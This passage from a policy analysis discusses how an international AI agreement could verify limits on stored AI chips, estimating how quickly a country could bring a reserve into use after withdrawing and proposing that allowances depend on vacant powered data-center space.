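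Inspectors would have to rely on fairly old-fashioned methods to check a limit on stored chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure such things as power use. All three observe chips at work, so they would reveal nothing about chips in storage. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. An agreement that covered stored chips would have to supplement these with physical counts, seals and serial numbers.

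The declared excess works best on these numbers, and a lifetime limit on storage would strengthen it. A single percentage limit would have to be about 35 percent to cover the small country's late site, and that would let the large country keep 1.75 million chips in reserve.

### Whether a generous limit permits a reserve

Any limit high enough to cover chips waiting for a late data center would also let a country with no delays store the same number of chips on purpose. Defenders of a high limit can reply that stored chips are harmless without power and buildings, which take longer to get than chips.

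The reply is sound for a country in the position of the United States in 2026. Its reserve would be 16 percent of five million chips, or 800,000, which would need about 2.3 gigawatts. If the country left the agreement without that power, it would wait years for a grid connection and transformers, and the other members would see the construction. The reserve would also lose a fifth of its value each year, about $8 billion, if chips last five years.

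It fails for a country that already has powered space, as China may have in its vacant halls. A fall in demand like the one in 2024 could empty powered halls in other countries too. At Amazon's announced rate of about 185,000 chips a month, a country with 2.3 gigawatts of suitable vacant space could install all 800,000 chips in a little over four months. If a country could withdraw on three months' notice, as under New START, the others would have about seven months from the notice until all the chips were running, which is too little time to build data centers in response.

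Even a country with no vacant halls could use the power its older chips are drawing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every year. At those rates, a system three years newer does about twice as much computing with the same electricity. A country could therefore store its newest chips, leave the agreement, and then replace its oldest chips with them. Cooling would limit this where the old halls are air-cooled.

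One remedy would be to make the allowance depend on how much vacant powered space an owner has. An owner whose chips are waiting for electricity has nowhere to plug them in. If it has a suitable powered hall standing empty, it has no innocent reason to keep many chips in a warehouse nearby. The agreement could grant the excess only to owners without such space, and subtract from every owner's allowance the number of chips its vacant halls could run. START I made a similar trade between spare missiles and loading equipment at silo bases.

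The hard part would be deciding which halls are suitable. An owner might truthfully say that its vacant hall does not suit the hardware or the customer, or it might leave the cooling unfinished to keep the hall off the list. Inspectors would need a record of each hall's power supply, cooling and compatible rack types, and would have to update it after every refit. An owner hiding a hall would at least have to conceal its power connection as well as its chips.
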